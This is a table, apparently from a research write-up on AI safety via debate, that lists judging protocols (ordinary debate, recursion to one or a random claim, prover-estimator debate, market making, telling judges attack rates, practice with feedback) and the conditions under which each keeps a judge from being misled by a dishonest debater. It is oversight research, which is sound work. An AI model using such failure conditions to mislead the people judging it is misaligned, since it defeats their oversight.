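|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | Step 2, sometimes step 3 | None, because the judge has to make the inference |
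| Fixed instruction to trust unchallenged claims | None, if the judge follows it | The opponent could have exposed a false claim in the time left |
| Recursion down to one claim | None, if the judge can check that claim | The honest debater can find the mistake |
| Recursion with a randomly chosen claim | None, if the judge can check that claim | The argument survives a few errors, and the choice really is random |
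| Prover-estimator debate | None | Alice has a stable argument, Bob knows roughly what she knows, and training teaches both to play well |
| Market making | None, but the judge must weigh the arguments | True arguments eventually convince the judge, and the adversary doesn't plan ahead |
| Telling judges how often Bob attacks true and false claims | Step 2 | The rates still describe the current debaters |
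| Telling judges how often uncontested claims are true | None | The same, and the flaws are ones that somebody can find |
| Practice with feedback | Step 2 at first, later perhaps habit | Practice debates resemble real ones, and somebody knows the answers |
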